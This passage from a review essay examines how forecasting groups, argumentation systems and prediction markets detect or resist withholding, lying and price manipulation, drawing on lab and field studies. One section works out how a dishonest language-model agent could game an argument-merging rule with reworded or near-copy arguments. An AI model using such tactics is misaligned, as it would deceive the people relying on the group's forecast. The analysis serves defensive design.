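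*Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates* (2015), by Dionysios Kontarinis and Francesca Toni, extended the study of detection to debates with many participants. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support as well as attack one another. A larger group makes withholding harder if several members might know the hidden fact. If each of five other members independently has a 20% chance of knowing that the parts were faulty, the chance that at least one of them knows is 67%. The benefit disappears if all five get their information from the same engineer. Support relations also help colluders, who can use them to back up one another's made-up arguments.

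### Checking forecasts against votes

Forecasting groups need probabilities, so the systems designed for them give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* and a later system called ArguCast use the same formula. An argument starts with a base score v. The formula combines the strengths of its attackers into a = 1 − (1−a₁)(1−a₂)…, and combines its supporters into s in the same way. The argument's final strength is

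v − v(a − s) if a is at least as large as s, and v + (1−v)(s − a) otherwise.

In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, a debate begins with a proposed forecast. Participants add arguments for increasing or decreasing it, then add pro and con arguments about those. Each participant votes between 0 and 1 on the pro and con arguments, and these votes become the base scores in their own copy of the argument graph. The arguments for an increase or a decrease all have a base score of 0.5.

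The system then calculates a confidence score by subtracting the average strength of the arguments for a decrease from the average strength of the arguments for an increase. The participant's forecast must be below the proposal if the score is negative and above it if the score is positive. The percentage change from the proposal cannot exceed the size of the score. The system blocks any forecast that breaks these rules until the participant revises it, changes a vote or adds an argument.

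Suppose the proposal is a 70% chance that the launch will be delayed. The only argument for lowering it is "the parts arrived early", and the only counterargument is "the parts were faulty". The engineer knows the parts were faulty but wants the group to forecast 35%.

| What happens to "the parts were faulty" | Strength of "the parts arrived early" | Confidence score | Forecasts the system allows |
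|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer honestly votes 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 only |
| The engineer falsely votes 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | at least 0.35 and below 0.70 |
| Nobody reveals it | 0.5 | −0.5 | at least 0.35 and below 0.70, for everyone |

The system blocks her if she votes honestly and enters 0.35, but lets her enter the same number if she votes falsely. The check therefore catches only careless liars and honest participants who are confused.

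Withholding has a worse effect, because the check then pushes honest participants in the direction the engineer wants. If nobody reveals that the parts were faulty, the system requires every participant to forecast below 0.70. An honest colleague who thinks 0.70 is about right cannot enter it without first adding another argument.

The requirement to add an argument does let other people examine the reason given for a forecast. A participant with private evidence for a forecast of 0.90 must put some reason into the graph before the system will accept that forecast. If confidentiality prevents them from sharing the evidence, they must either invent a reason or leave the forecast alone.

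In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, Irwin, Rago and Toni replayed four debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The debates included 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments by 242 users. The users had never voted on arguments, so the researchers used software to generate about 4,700 votes by matching comments to arguments. The software set a vote to 0.5 if the user had not mentioned the argument, which was the most common case. The system flagged 82% of the forecasts and replaced each of these with the nearest forecast it allowed.

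The overall Brier score fell from 0.217 to 0.204, an improvement of about 6%. The paper reports an average fall of 33%, but its results don't support that figure. The score fell by 15%, 47% and 5% on three questions and rose by 24% on the fourth. The high share of flagged forecasts matters more for detecting dishonesty, because a flag is very weak evidence that a forecaster is dishonest if the system flags four out of five ordinary forecasts. Real votes might produce fewer flags than simulated ones.

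Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Forecasting*, also ran a small study with people. A group that used the system had a Brier score 21% lower than a group that talked in a chatroom, and it made 151% more contributions to the debate. This is encouraging for honest groups, but no participant had instructions to deceive. The study also compared whole systems, so the improvement may have come from the structured debate rather than from blocking forecasts.

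In *ArguCast*, Gorur, Rago and Toni propose checking votes as well as forecasts. Participants vote for or against arguments, and an argument they skip gets a base score of 0.5 in their copy of the graph. A participant who votes for an argument must regard its supporters as at least as strong as its attackers, and the reverse holds for a vote against. Their forecast must also fall on the same side of 0.5 as the strength their votes imply for the conclusion.

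This makes it harder to stay silent about an argument that someone else has raised. Suppose a colleague reveals that the parts were faulty, and the engineer votes for "the parts arrived early" but skips the argument about faults. The skipped argument counts as an attacker with strength 0.5, and "the parts arrived early" has no supporters, so she fails the check. She can pass by voting against the argument about faults. The implied strength of "the launch will slip" is then 0, and she may forecast 0.1.

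The check has not stopped her, but it has made her record a false statement where she could otherwise have been evasive. If the inspection report later comes out, the group can look up how she voted, which could deter someone who will need the group's trust again. When Gorur and colleagues described ArguCast in 2023, they had not yet built these checks into the live system or measured their effect on accuracy.

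### A simulated market of arguing agents

Ontañón and Plaza's simulated market shows in more detail what agents can gain from exchanging arguments. Their paper has no date, but its newest references are from 2007. The agents, which did not use language models, sorted sponges into three biological orders by comparing them with past cases. Each test used a fifth of the 280 sponges.

An agent's argument consists of a classification and the features that justify it, such as a certain type of smooth skeleton. The agent's confidence in an argument is (Y + 1)/(Y + N + 2), where Y is the number of the agent's own cases that fit the argument and N is the number that contradict it. An agent with four cases in favour and none against has a confidence of 5/6 and bets 83 units out of a maximum of 100.

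Before betting, an agent discusses the sponge with each of its acquaintances in turn. The two agents state their arguments, then take turns trying to rebut each other. An agent first looks for a counterargument, a more specific rule that leads to a different classification. If it can't find one, it looks for a counterexample, a single past case that contradicts the other agent's argument. The discussion ends when they agree or when neither has offered a rebuttal for two turns.

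Discussion raised the group's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Individual agents' accuracy rose much more, from 74.21% without discussion to 88.16% with four acquaintances, so pooling added less. The market was 15.5 percentage points more accurate than its average member without discussion, but only 2.9 points more accurate with four acquaintances.

Ontañón and Plaza then gave the agents unrepresentative samples. They measured bias as the distance between the shares of the three orders in an agent's sample and in the full set. At a bias of 0.8, an agent has seen almost nothing but one order. (The paper's table labels its last set of results 0.6, but the text makes clear that they are for 0.8.)

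| Bias of each agent's sample | Majority vote | Market, no discussion | Market, four acquaintances | Individual agents, no discussion | Individual agents, four acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.93% | 89.71% | 91.07% | 74.21% | 88.16% |
| 0.2 | 89.00% | 90.14% | 91.36% | 73.01% | 87.49% |
| 0.4 | 84.86% | 88.71% | 90.79% | 66.43% | 82.16% |
| 0.6 | 83.29% | 86.29% | 89.21% | 58.05% | 75.51% |
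| 0.8 | 55.57% | 49.71% | 66.93% | 38.63% | 55.44% |

With discussion, the market stayed close to 90% accurate up to a bias of 0.6, where agents on their own were right only 58% of the time. At 0.8, discussion recovered only part of the loss. This is good evidence that honest discussion can correct for one-sided evidence when other members hold the missing cases. It is weaker evidence about withholding, where a dishonest acquaintance would choose which cases to keep back. In these runs, each agent lacked cases by chance, and its acquaintances always supplied any rebuttal they could find.

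The protocol is also more vulnerable to invented cases than to invented rules. An agent tests the rule in a counterargument against its own cases and adopts it only if it has more confidence in that rule than in its current argument, but it adds a counterexample to its memory without any test. In the earlier example of four cases in favour and none against, one invented sponge would lower the agent's confidence in its argument from 0.83 to 0.71, and three would lower it to 0.56. The agents in the simulation forgot these cases after each problem to keep the tests independent. Ontañón and Plaza planned to let later agents keep them, which would allow invented cases to affect future forecasts too.

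The payment rule gives agents a reason to mislead one another. If the group's answer is right, the agents that bet on it divide the whole pool plus a 10% bonus, in proportion to their bets. Suppose all eight agents bet 100 units. If all are right, each makes a profit of 10 units, but if only five are right, each of those five makes a profit of 76. An agent therefore gains by misleading up to three others, as long as the group's answer stays right. The researchers argue that the payment encourages agents to exchange arguments with two acquaintances, because average rewards peaked at that number, at 12.14 units. But under the published formula, average profit can't exceed 10 units when bets are capped at 100, so this part of the result needs checking.

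### Merging the arguments of language models

*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) applies the same strength formula to arguments that language models generate. Each agent writes arguments for and against a claim about the future and gives each one a base score. Some agents first retrieve newspaper summaries from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*. A program then merges the agents' graphs. It combines two arguments if they have the same relation to the same point and their wording is similar enough. The merged argument gets either the average or the highest of the original scores.

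They tested combinations of two and three agents on 2,923 questions from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus, another forecasting site. They used older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, whose training had ended before the events occurred. On the Good Judgment Open questions, one model was right 57% of the time and another 75%, and their merged graph with averaged scores was right 76%. Many other combinations beat only the weaker agent or neither. Retrieval helped more consistently on Metaculus, where it raised one model's accuracy from 68% to 81%.

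None of these agents was dishonest, and Gorur and colleagues leave misleading data and biased sources to future work. The merging rule offers some protection against repetition, but it is a weak defence against an agent that is good at rephrasing, because the program compares wording. If a claim starts at 0.5 and a liar attacks it with a false argument whose score is 0.6, the claim's strength falls to 0.2. Repeating the argument in similar words changes nothing, but if the liar writes three versions that the program fails to recognise as similar, their combined strength is 0.936 and the claim falls to 0.032.

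Whether merged arguments take the average or the highest score also affects how a liar can manipulate the result. If an honest agent attacks a claim with a well-founded argument scored at 0.9, the claim falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Under averaging, a liar can weaken that argument without disputing it by submitting a near-copy scored at 0, which halves the merged score and raises the claim to 0.275. Taking the highest score prevents this, but lets a liar strengthen a feeble argument by submitting a copy scored at 1. Averaging was usually more accurate in the tests with honest agents, but to use it safely, a group would need someone other than the agents to set the scores.

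Adding agents with different sources is a sensible precaution against withholding, because one agent may find what another leaves out. But in these tests, the arguments based on the two newspapers overlapped heavily. A second agent that reads much the same news is unlikely to supply a fact found only in the first agent's private documents.

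## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter hands out the signals and so knows who withheld or misstated what. Such experiments can therefore show whether people hide or falsify information and whether their colleagues notice. The oldest experiments used discussion groups in which nobody had any reason to be dishonest.

### How honest groups lose private facts

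In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad points and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every member read all of this information. In the others, each member read only part of it, but the four members together had all of it.

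The researchers split the facts so that A looked bad to each member individually. Everyone read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points, a different two for each member. In one version, everyone also read all of B's good points and only one of its bad points, so that B looked best. In another, half the group read facts that favoured B and the other half read facts that favoured C.

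| What members read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Members who preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Part, with B looking best to all | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Part, with B looking best to half and C to the other half | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Support for A fell in both versions with split information, although discussion should have revealed A's strengths. Only seven of these groups chose A, and each of the seven happened to include at least two members who already preferred A. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement between supporters of B and C to bring out more facts, but it didn't help. Members of these groups remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion than before, although most had read those points at the start.

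Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Forgetting probably contributed too, since the researchers collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion began.

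*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of such hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with split information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone knew everything. Groups also mentioned more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only one member knew, by two standard deviations, which is a very large gap for psychology. Groups that mentioned a larger share of their private facts made better decisions.

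Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar link in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

These results make silence poor evidence of dishonesty. Suppose a group knows that one member has a certain fact, and the group thinks there is a 10% chance that she would hide it on purpose. If honest members fail to mention such a fact 70% of the time, her silence raises that probability only to 14%. A study of deliberate withholding therefore needs a comparison group of honest people, because they would also leave out many of the facts.

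### Rivalry, concealment and lies

In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (2009), Toma and Butera compared cooperating and competing groups of three on a hidden-profile task. Competing members withheld more of their private facts than cooperating members did, but the two did not differ significantly on facts that everyone knew. In a second experiment, mistrust helped predict how competing members shared and used information.

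Competing groups also made worse decisions, and their members were more reluctant to give up their initial preferences. In Toma and Butera's statistical analysis, this reluctance accounted for the worse decisions and the withholding of facts did not. This analysis relies on correlations within the experiment, so it does not prove that the withholding was harmless. But it suggests that rivalry can make a forecast worse even when members share every fact, because rivals are slow to change their minds.

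In *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do when sharing information*, Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) studied lying as well as withholding. Their "information pooling game" combines a hidden profile with a public good dilemma, in which everyone benefits from what the others contribute but each person has reason to hold back. Across three experiments, pro-social people, who care about the joint result, honestly revealed facts that were both private and important, while selfish people concealed those facts or lied about them.

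*Information sharing as strategic behaviour* (Balau and Utz, 2016), which builds on this game, describes how selfish players shared public, unimportant facts to look cooperative. A group that judges honesty by how much each member contributes will therefore misjudge these players. A member who repeats five facts that everyone knows and hides one decisive fact will look more forthcoming than a member who shares only one useful fact.

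People lie more often when they gain more from it and less often when it costs others more. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, told a sender which of two options would pay a receiver more. The sender then sent a message claiming that one option was better for the receiver, who chose between them without knowing the amounts. When a successful lie earned the sender an extra $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. Only 17% lied when the receiver stood to lose $10 for the same gain, and 52% lied when both amounts were $10.

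Many of Gneezy's senders gave up money to tell the truth, which the theory of scoring rules and markets does not allow for. But people may also give up money to lie. In a sender–receiver experiment by Cabrales and co-authors, some players seemed to dislike lying, yet players misled one another more than in earlier such experiments. The researchers attribute this to senders who did not want the receiver to end up with more than they had. In a forecasting contest with a public ranking, someone with this motive might mislead a rival even when the payment rule makes honesty more profitable.

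Other experiments rule out lying and leave silence as the only way to mislead. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory that others can infer what a silent agent is hiding. One player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number, and the first player did better when the guess was high. In Milgrom's model, only the lowest number would stay hidden. In the experiment, players revealed high numbers and withheld lower ones, and the guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback.

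Jansen and Pollak (2014) studied a case in which silence is harder to interpret, because the silent party might have had nothing to reveal. Their subjects ran rival firms that might or might not receive information about demand, and those who received it often disclosed it selectively, as the theory predicts. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the information structure or the type of competition. Ordinary subjects can evidently work out how to profit from silence, and Jin, Luca and Martin's results suggest that their audience is slower to learn what the silence means.

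### Can a facilitator get the missing facts out?

If much private information goes unmentioned because nobody asks for it, a facilitator who asks should help. Two recent experiments used a language model as the facilitator.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) ran a pre-registered experiment with 281 online groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were 30 facts about the cities. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and the runner-up, Myloria, scored 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and Myloria looked best to every member. Unlike the students in 1985, members could consult their own facts throughout the discussion.

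Some groups had no help, and others began with a written reminder to share what they knew. A third set had a human facilitator, an untrained participant with no facts about the cities. The rest had the language model GPT-4o, which had instructions to track the pros and cons and make sure everyone shared what they knew. It sent each group a message every 90 seconds.

| Help | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose the best city | Groups that would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned |
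|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| Language model | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with the language model mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than unaided groups, a moderate to large effect. The gain seems to have come at least partly from members who would otherwise have contributed nothing new. The model addressed a particular person in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. However, the extra facts did not improve decisions. The differences in the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance.

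The last column shows that many groups mentioned enough to identify Eldoron but still chose another city. They gave more weight to facts about Myloria. Each additional point in Eldoron's favour went with 48% higher odds of choosing it over Myloria, while each additional point for Myloria went with 52% lower odds. Toma and Butera found a similar attachment to first impressions in competing groups, but these groups had no reason to compete. Members may still discount a fact after a facilitator gets it into the discussion.

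Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had better results with a facilitator that did more than collect facts. Their 138 groups of three chose between job candidates, each with ten attributes. Every member saw four attributes that the others also saw and two that nobody else did. Whenever a member sent a message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest rating was above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote that kind of message. In some groups the messages went to everyone, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

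Unaided groups agreed on the best candidate 32.6% of the time. This rose to 56.5% both in groups with a shared facilitator and in groups with private facilitators. Of the six private facts about the best candidate, unaided groups mentioned 1.7 on average, compared with 2.3 in groups with a shared facilitator and 1.9 in groups with private facilitators. Only the increase to 2.3 was statistically significant, so groups with private facilitators improved their decisions just as much without clearly sharing more facts.

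Part of the improvement may have come from greater agreement rather than better information. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. The task was also easier than Alsobay's in some respects. Córdova and colleagues told members exactly how to identify the best candidate, and each member's facts pointed to a different person, so no single wrong answer had everyone's support at the start. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference made facilitation succeed.

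Neither experiment gave anyone a reason to hide a fact. Alsobay and colleagues paid a flat fee, and Córdova and colleagues offered every member the same bonus if the group chose correctly. The evidence therefore supports using facilitators to recover facts that people overlook or don't bother to mention. It doesn't show that facilitators can recover facts that people want to hide, and there are reasons to expect less success. Neither facilitator had access to the facts, so it could detect that someone had said little but not that they had left out the decisive point. A member who wants to hide something can also answer a prompt to contribute by repeating something harmless, as the selfish players in the pooling game did.

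A more specific question might work better. If a facilitator asks the engineer from the launch example whether anyone tested the parts, she has to reveal the result, refuse to answer or lie. Some people will withhold information but dislike lying, so a direct question could recover part of what they would otherwise hide. It could also lead people to lie when they would have stayed silent, and in the earlier example of five signals, a believed lie did nearly eight times as much expected damage as silence. An experiment could measure which effect is larger by giving some members a reason to conceal information and varying the facilitator's questions.

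The closest evidence comes from changes to the design of sharing systems. In two experiments, Balau and Utz compared a "push" display, which puts information in front of people, with a "pull" display, which makes people fetch it. People shared more private facts with the push display, and the effect was strongest among pro-social people, who were the least inclined to conceal information anyway. In a separate study, Balau and Utz (2016) found that people shared more private facts if they saw power as responsibility for others, or if the system had a "Trust" button as well as a "Like" button.

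### Markets with paid manipulators

In a market, a dishonest agent can mislead others by trading at prices that don't reflect its beliefs. *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2013) found that manipulators could destroy the information in prices.

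Three related experiments help explain the difference. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, Oprea and colleagues (2008) added people who did not trade but had to forecast an asset's value from its price. In *Information Aggregation in Experimental Asset Markets in the Presence of a Manipulator*, Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) used a computer program as the manipulator. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) studied managers who could base a decision on the market.

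| Experiment | Manipulators | Their aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Half of the 12 traders | A bonus for a higher median price, on top of trading profits | No detectable loss of accuracy in prices |
| Oprea and colleagues | Some of the traders | To influence the observers' forecasts | They tried to move prices, but observers' forecasts were no less accurate |
| Veiga and Vorsatz | A program with no private information | To buy early and sell later | Average prices rose only if the asset had its lowest value and insiders knew this for certain |
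| Deck, Lin and Porter | Well-funded traders | Solely to mislead forecasters | Prices lost their information and misled the forecasters |
| Choo, Kaplan and Zultan | Traders with an interest in a manager's decision | To influence that decision | Managers made too little use of prices, even when they only suspected manipulation |

Money is probably the most important difference. In a simple example, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and seven honest traders who know that the probability is 20% own two contracts each. Nobody may sell a contract they do not own. If a manipulator with at least $11.20 offers 80 cents per contract, the honest traders sell all 14. They then have nothing left to sell, so the price stays at 80 cents. A manipulator with only $8 runs out of money after buying ten contracts, and the owners of the other four can push the price back down. The honest traders are equally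 well informed in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether they run out of contracts before the manipulator runs out of money.

The 14 contracts cost the manipulator $8.40 more than they are worth on average, and whether it will accept that loss depends on its aim. Traders who also care about their trading profits, as in the 2006 experiment, will stop when the next overpriced purchase costs more than it adds to their bonus. Deck, Lin and Porter's manipulators had no competing aim, so overpaying did not deter them. They were more like a political campaign that treats its trading losses as an advertising expense.

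The effect of manipulation also depends on whether other traders can work out its direction. In the 2006 experiment, traders without a bonus offset the bias in the manipulators' offers by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. That fits Hanson and Oprea's later theory, in which traders correct for the manipulation they expect. Traders have a harder task when a purchase could come from either a manipulator or someone with good information, which may explain the odd pattern that Veiga and Vorsatz found. Traders who believe that some people know the asset's exact value have good reason to read early purchases as good news, and they are most mistaken when the value is at its lowest.

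These conclusions are uncertain because the experiments differ in several ways at once. A direct test would keep the same market and vary only the manipulator's budget.

Manipulation can also do harm without moving the price, as the managers in Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's experiment showed. Suppose a manager sees a price of 0.90 and thinks that a quarter of the markets showing that price are manipulated. If a manipulated price carries no information and the event is then 50% likely, the manager's best forecast is 0.80. If the market is not manipulated, forecasting 0.80 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, while ignoring the price and forecasting 0.50 adds 0.16. An opponent of a well-run market may therefore be able to do harm without trading in it, by spreading a credible rumour of manipulation.

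### Waiting and bluffing for profit

In most of these markets, the manipulators had an outside reason to push the price. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested whether traders in markets that use market scoring rules withhold information or bluff simply to earn more from the market itself. Their experiment varied whether people traded in a fixed order or whenever they liked, and whether the traders' signals were substitutes or complements.

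In the markets with a fixed order, traders delayed more when their signals were complements, and information reached the price more slowly, as the theory predicts. Jian and Sami found no support for the prediction that traders would also bluff more. This counts less against the theory because, in the earlier game with two private bits, Alice earned more by waiting until Bob had traded than by bluffing. Waiting is also simpler, because she does not have to guess how Bob will interpret a false trade.

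Markets with a fixed order were more accurate than markets in which people traded freely. Whether traders stated a probability directly or bought and sold securities made no significant difference. A sponsor worried about strategic delay may therefore gain more from controlling the order of trades than from redesigning the trading interface. But a fixed order is practical only for a small group whose members are available when their turn comes.

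### Small stakes, students and artificial signals

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that laboratory markets usually consist of undergraduates with stylised information, such as the number of balls in an urn, and that a study can typically run only a handful of markets. Trades within one market depend on each other, so a market with 500 trades is still close to a single observation. Suppose a study runs eight markets with manipulators and eight without, and the final price typically varies by 10 percentage points from one market to the next. The margin of error on the difference is then about 11 points. The study could find no significant effect even if manipulators distorted the price enough to change a decision.

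Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A student may decide that a clear conscience is worth more than the extra dollar they could earn by lying, and Gneezy found that larger gains can produce more lies. But people rarely lose a job or a friendship over a lie in the laboratory. Most of these subjects were strangers who would never meet again, whereas an employee who misleads colleagues has to go on working with them. The finding that 52% of senders lied for $10 therefore can't be used to estimate how many employees would lie to protect a project.

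Artificial signals make a clean experiment possible, but they also remove some of the ways people catch liars. In most of these designs, nobody can look for further evidence, call a supplier or ask to see the inspection report. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on new informed traders being attracted by the profits from correcting a false price, but the group of traders in these experiments is usually fixed. It is encouraging when a laboratory market resists manipulation without such help, but a market that fails might have recovered with more time and more traders.

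Artificial signals let an experimenter define precisely which fact is private and what counts as a lie about it, but they also make some kinds of dishonesty harder. A real expert can choose a misleading comparison, exaggerate her uncertainty or describe a problem so vaguely that nobody recognises it. Experiments that offer a choice between revealing, concealing and falsifying a fact do not measure how often people do these things.

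## Field experiments and records from working prediction markets

In working prediction markets, traders choose which real events to bet on, and they often have weeks or months to correct a false price. But an outsider rarely knows which traders are being dishonest. Rasooly and Rozzi solved this problem by placing misleading bets themselves and choosing their direction at random.

### Random bets on 817 markets

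The researchers used Manifold, a website with about 10,000 active users, where users create most of the markets. People bet there in a play currency called mana, which they could donate to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. Each of the 817 markets asked a yes-or-no question, had at least ten traders and had at least 30 days left. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers gave each market an equal chance of one of three treatments: a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five points, or no bet. They excluded markets in which the bet would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

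The bets opened a gap of ten points between the average prices of the markets pushed up and those pushed down.

| Time after the bet | Gap (points) | 95% margin of error | Share of the original gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | ±0.9 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | ±1.8 | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | ±2.6 | 56% |

Other traders made most of their corrections in the first week. At day 60, the gap was 5.9 points among the 771 unresolved markets (46 had already resolved). The effect of the downward bets is less certain by then, since prices the researchers had pushed down averaged only 1.2 points below those they had left alone across all the markets, a difference that could be due to chance.

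The damage to accuracy was small. Moving a well-calibrated price by 2.8 points, half the gap at 60 days, adds 0.0008 to the expected Brier score. The same error matters more to someone who acts when the price crosses a threshold.

Some markets resisted the bets better than others. The table gives the gap after one week.

| Market feature | Gap in markets with the feature | Gap in other markets |
|---|---|---|
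| Trading in the 24 hours before the bet | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| At least the median number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| At least the median total volume | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Of the five differences, only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and one such result in five could easily be luck. But all five are in the direction the researchers' model predicted. Markets with more traders closed more of the gap, though 63% of it remained after a week even in the quarter of markets with the most traders.

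A false price can last even if nobody believes it. On Manifold, an automated market maker sets the price, which doesn't change until somebody trades. In one of Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 risk-averse traders with fixed beliefs reversed only about 40% of a five-point push to the price, because betting more against it was not worth the risk. When simulated traders adopted the market price as their own belief, they reversed none of it. The field experiment doesn't show how much of the persistence came from inattention, caution or persuasion.

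Play money does not seem to explain the result. In late 2024, Manifold introduced a second currency that users could redeem for about a dollar a unit. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 of these markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 per bet. On each of the six days for which they had complete data, the average price was higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. Among markets with recent trading, other traders undid 43% of the gap, compared with 51% after a week in similar play-money markets. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the currencies.

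A random bet can stand in for a misreport because in both cases other traders see a price that has moved as if somebody had evidence. But the researchers had no signal of their own to hide. If the engineer in the launch example bets on an on-time launch, she also keeps the faulty parts secret, and if nobody else knows about them, the other traders can't fully correct the price.

Random bets differ from a liar's bets in other ways too. A random bet sometimes moves a mistaken price towards the truth, while a liar deliberately moves it away, so anyone who knows better gains more by correcting it. But a liar can also bet repeatedly and post misleading comments. Rasooly and Rozzi think their single bets understate how far a determined manipulator could move a price. They also suspect that a much larger push would look less credible and fade faster, but they did not test this.

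### Why earlier field tests found no lasting effect

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

Because Camerer cancelled his racetrack bets, he tested whether a temporary false signal changes other people's bets. The Manifold bets, by contrast, stayed in the market until somebody traded against them. The odds on a horse depend on its share of the betting pool. If people have bet $1,000, including $200 on one horse, another $100 on that horse raises its share from 20% to 27%. Cancelling the $100 bet returns the share to 20% unless other bettors have reacted.

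For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) made 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election. They also studied attempts to manipulate American election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look more likely to win. They found that the effects on prices faded quickly.

The historical records show that people tried to manipulate prices, but not what the prices would have been without those attempts. The 15 bets were too few to detect a modest lasting effect. If the Manifold experiment had used 15 markets instead of 817, its margin of error would have been about 6 points after a week and 13 points after a month. The 13-point margin is nearly twice the gap that remained after a month.

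Correction should also be faster at a racetrack or in a presidential election market, partly because traders don't wait as long for the outcome. Suppose a bet pushes a price from 0.50 to 0.55, and another trader knows that 0.50 is right. A "no" contract now costs 45 cents and is worth 50 cents on average, an expected profit of 11%. That is an excellent return on a race that starts in a few minutes. If the question takes two years to resolve, the return is about 5% a year on a bet that loses everything half the time.

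Outside information also helps. Racegoers see many similar races and probably agree roughly on the odds, and election traders can look at polls, but traders on an obscure Manifold question may have little information besides the market price. The results for questions that were also on Metaculus fit this explanation, although that difference was not significant at the 5% level. A popular market also has more people with money to bet against a false price. Nobody has varied these features at random, so their relative importance is unknown.

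### A simulation of a wealthy, biased trader

The Manifold bets were tiny, but some markets now accept very large ones. PredictIt, an older American site, limited each trader to a few thousand dollars per market. In 2024, a French trader on Polymarket, a much larger site, bet $45 million that Donald Trump would win the election, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so a large one-sided bet does not prove manipulation.

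Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated such a trader, whom they call a "whale". At every step of the simulation, 100 ordinary traders receive noisy news about the true value of a contract, while the whale sticks to a valuation that is wrong. In a simplified version of the model, the error in the price settles at

whale's share of all the money × error in the whale's valuation.

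If the right price is 0.50, a whale that has 40% of the money and values the contract at 0.60 moves the price to 0.54. Smart and colleagues found that a whale with this valuation needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, which suggests that the market is considerably resistant to manipulation. But the threshold depends on how far the whale's valuation is from the truth. By the same calculation, which is less reliable for large errors, a whale that valued the contract at 0.90 would need only 10% of the money to cause the same four-point error.

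How long a distortion lasts depends on the other traders. In the mathematical version, the error after a shock dies away if some of the money belongs to traders who neither fully copy the market price nor fully ignore new information. It dies away more slowly when traders are reluctant to change their minds. In simulations where the whale had 30% of the money, weak or moderate herding made little difference to the recovery. When all the ordinary traders adopted the market price as their own valuation, the error shrank more slowly and the price swung back and forth.

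The simulation's assumptions favor the market because everyone reconsiders their position at every step and keeps receiving new, independent information about the truth. Traders on Manifold often left a market alone for a day or more, which probably helps explain why bets of $2 or less had lasting effects there. The model also leaves out the whale's motives, so it cannot show how often wealthy traders would try this.

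### Changing the outcome instead of the forecast

The chance to profit by correcting a false price protects a market from manipulation only if manipulators can't change the outcome or the measurement that settles the bets. If they can, traders who bet against the false price lose money.

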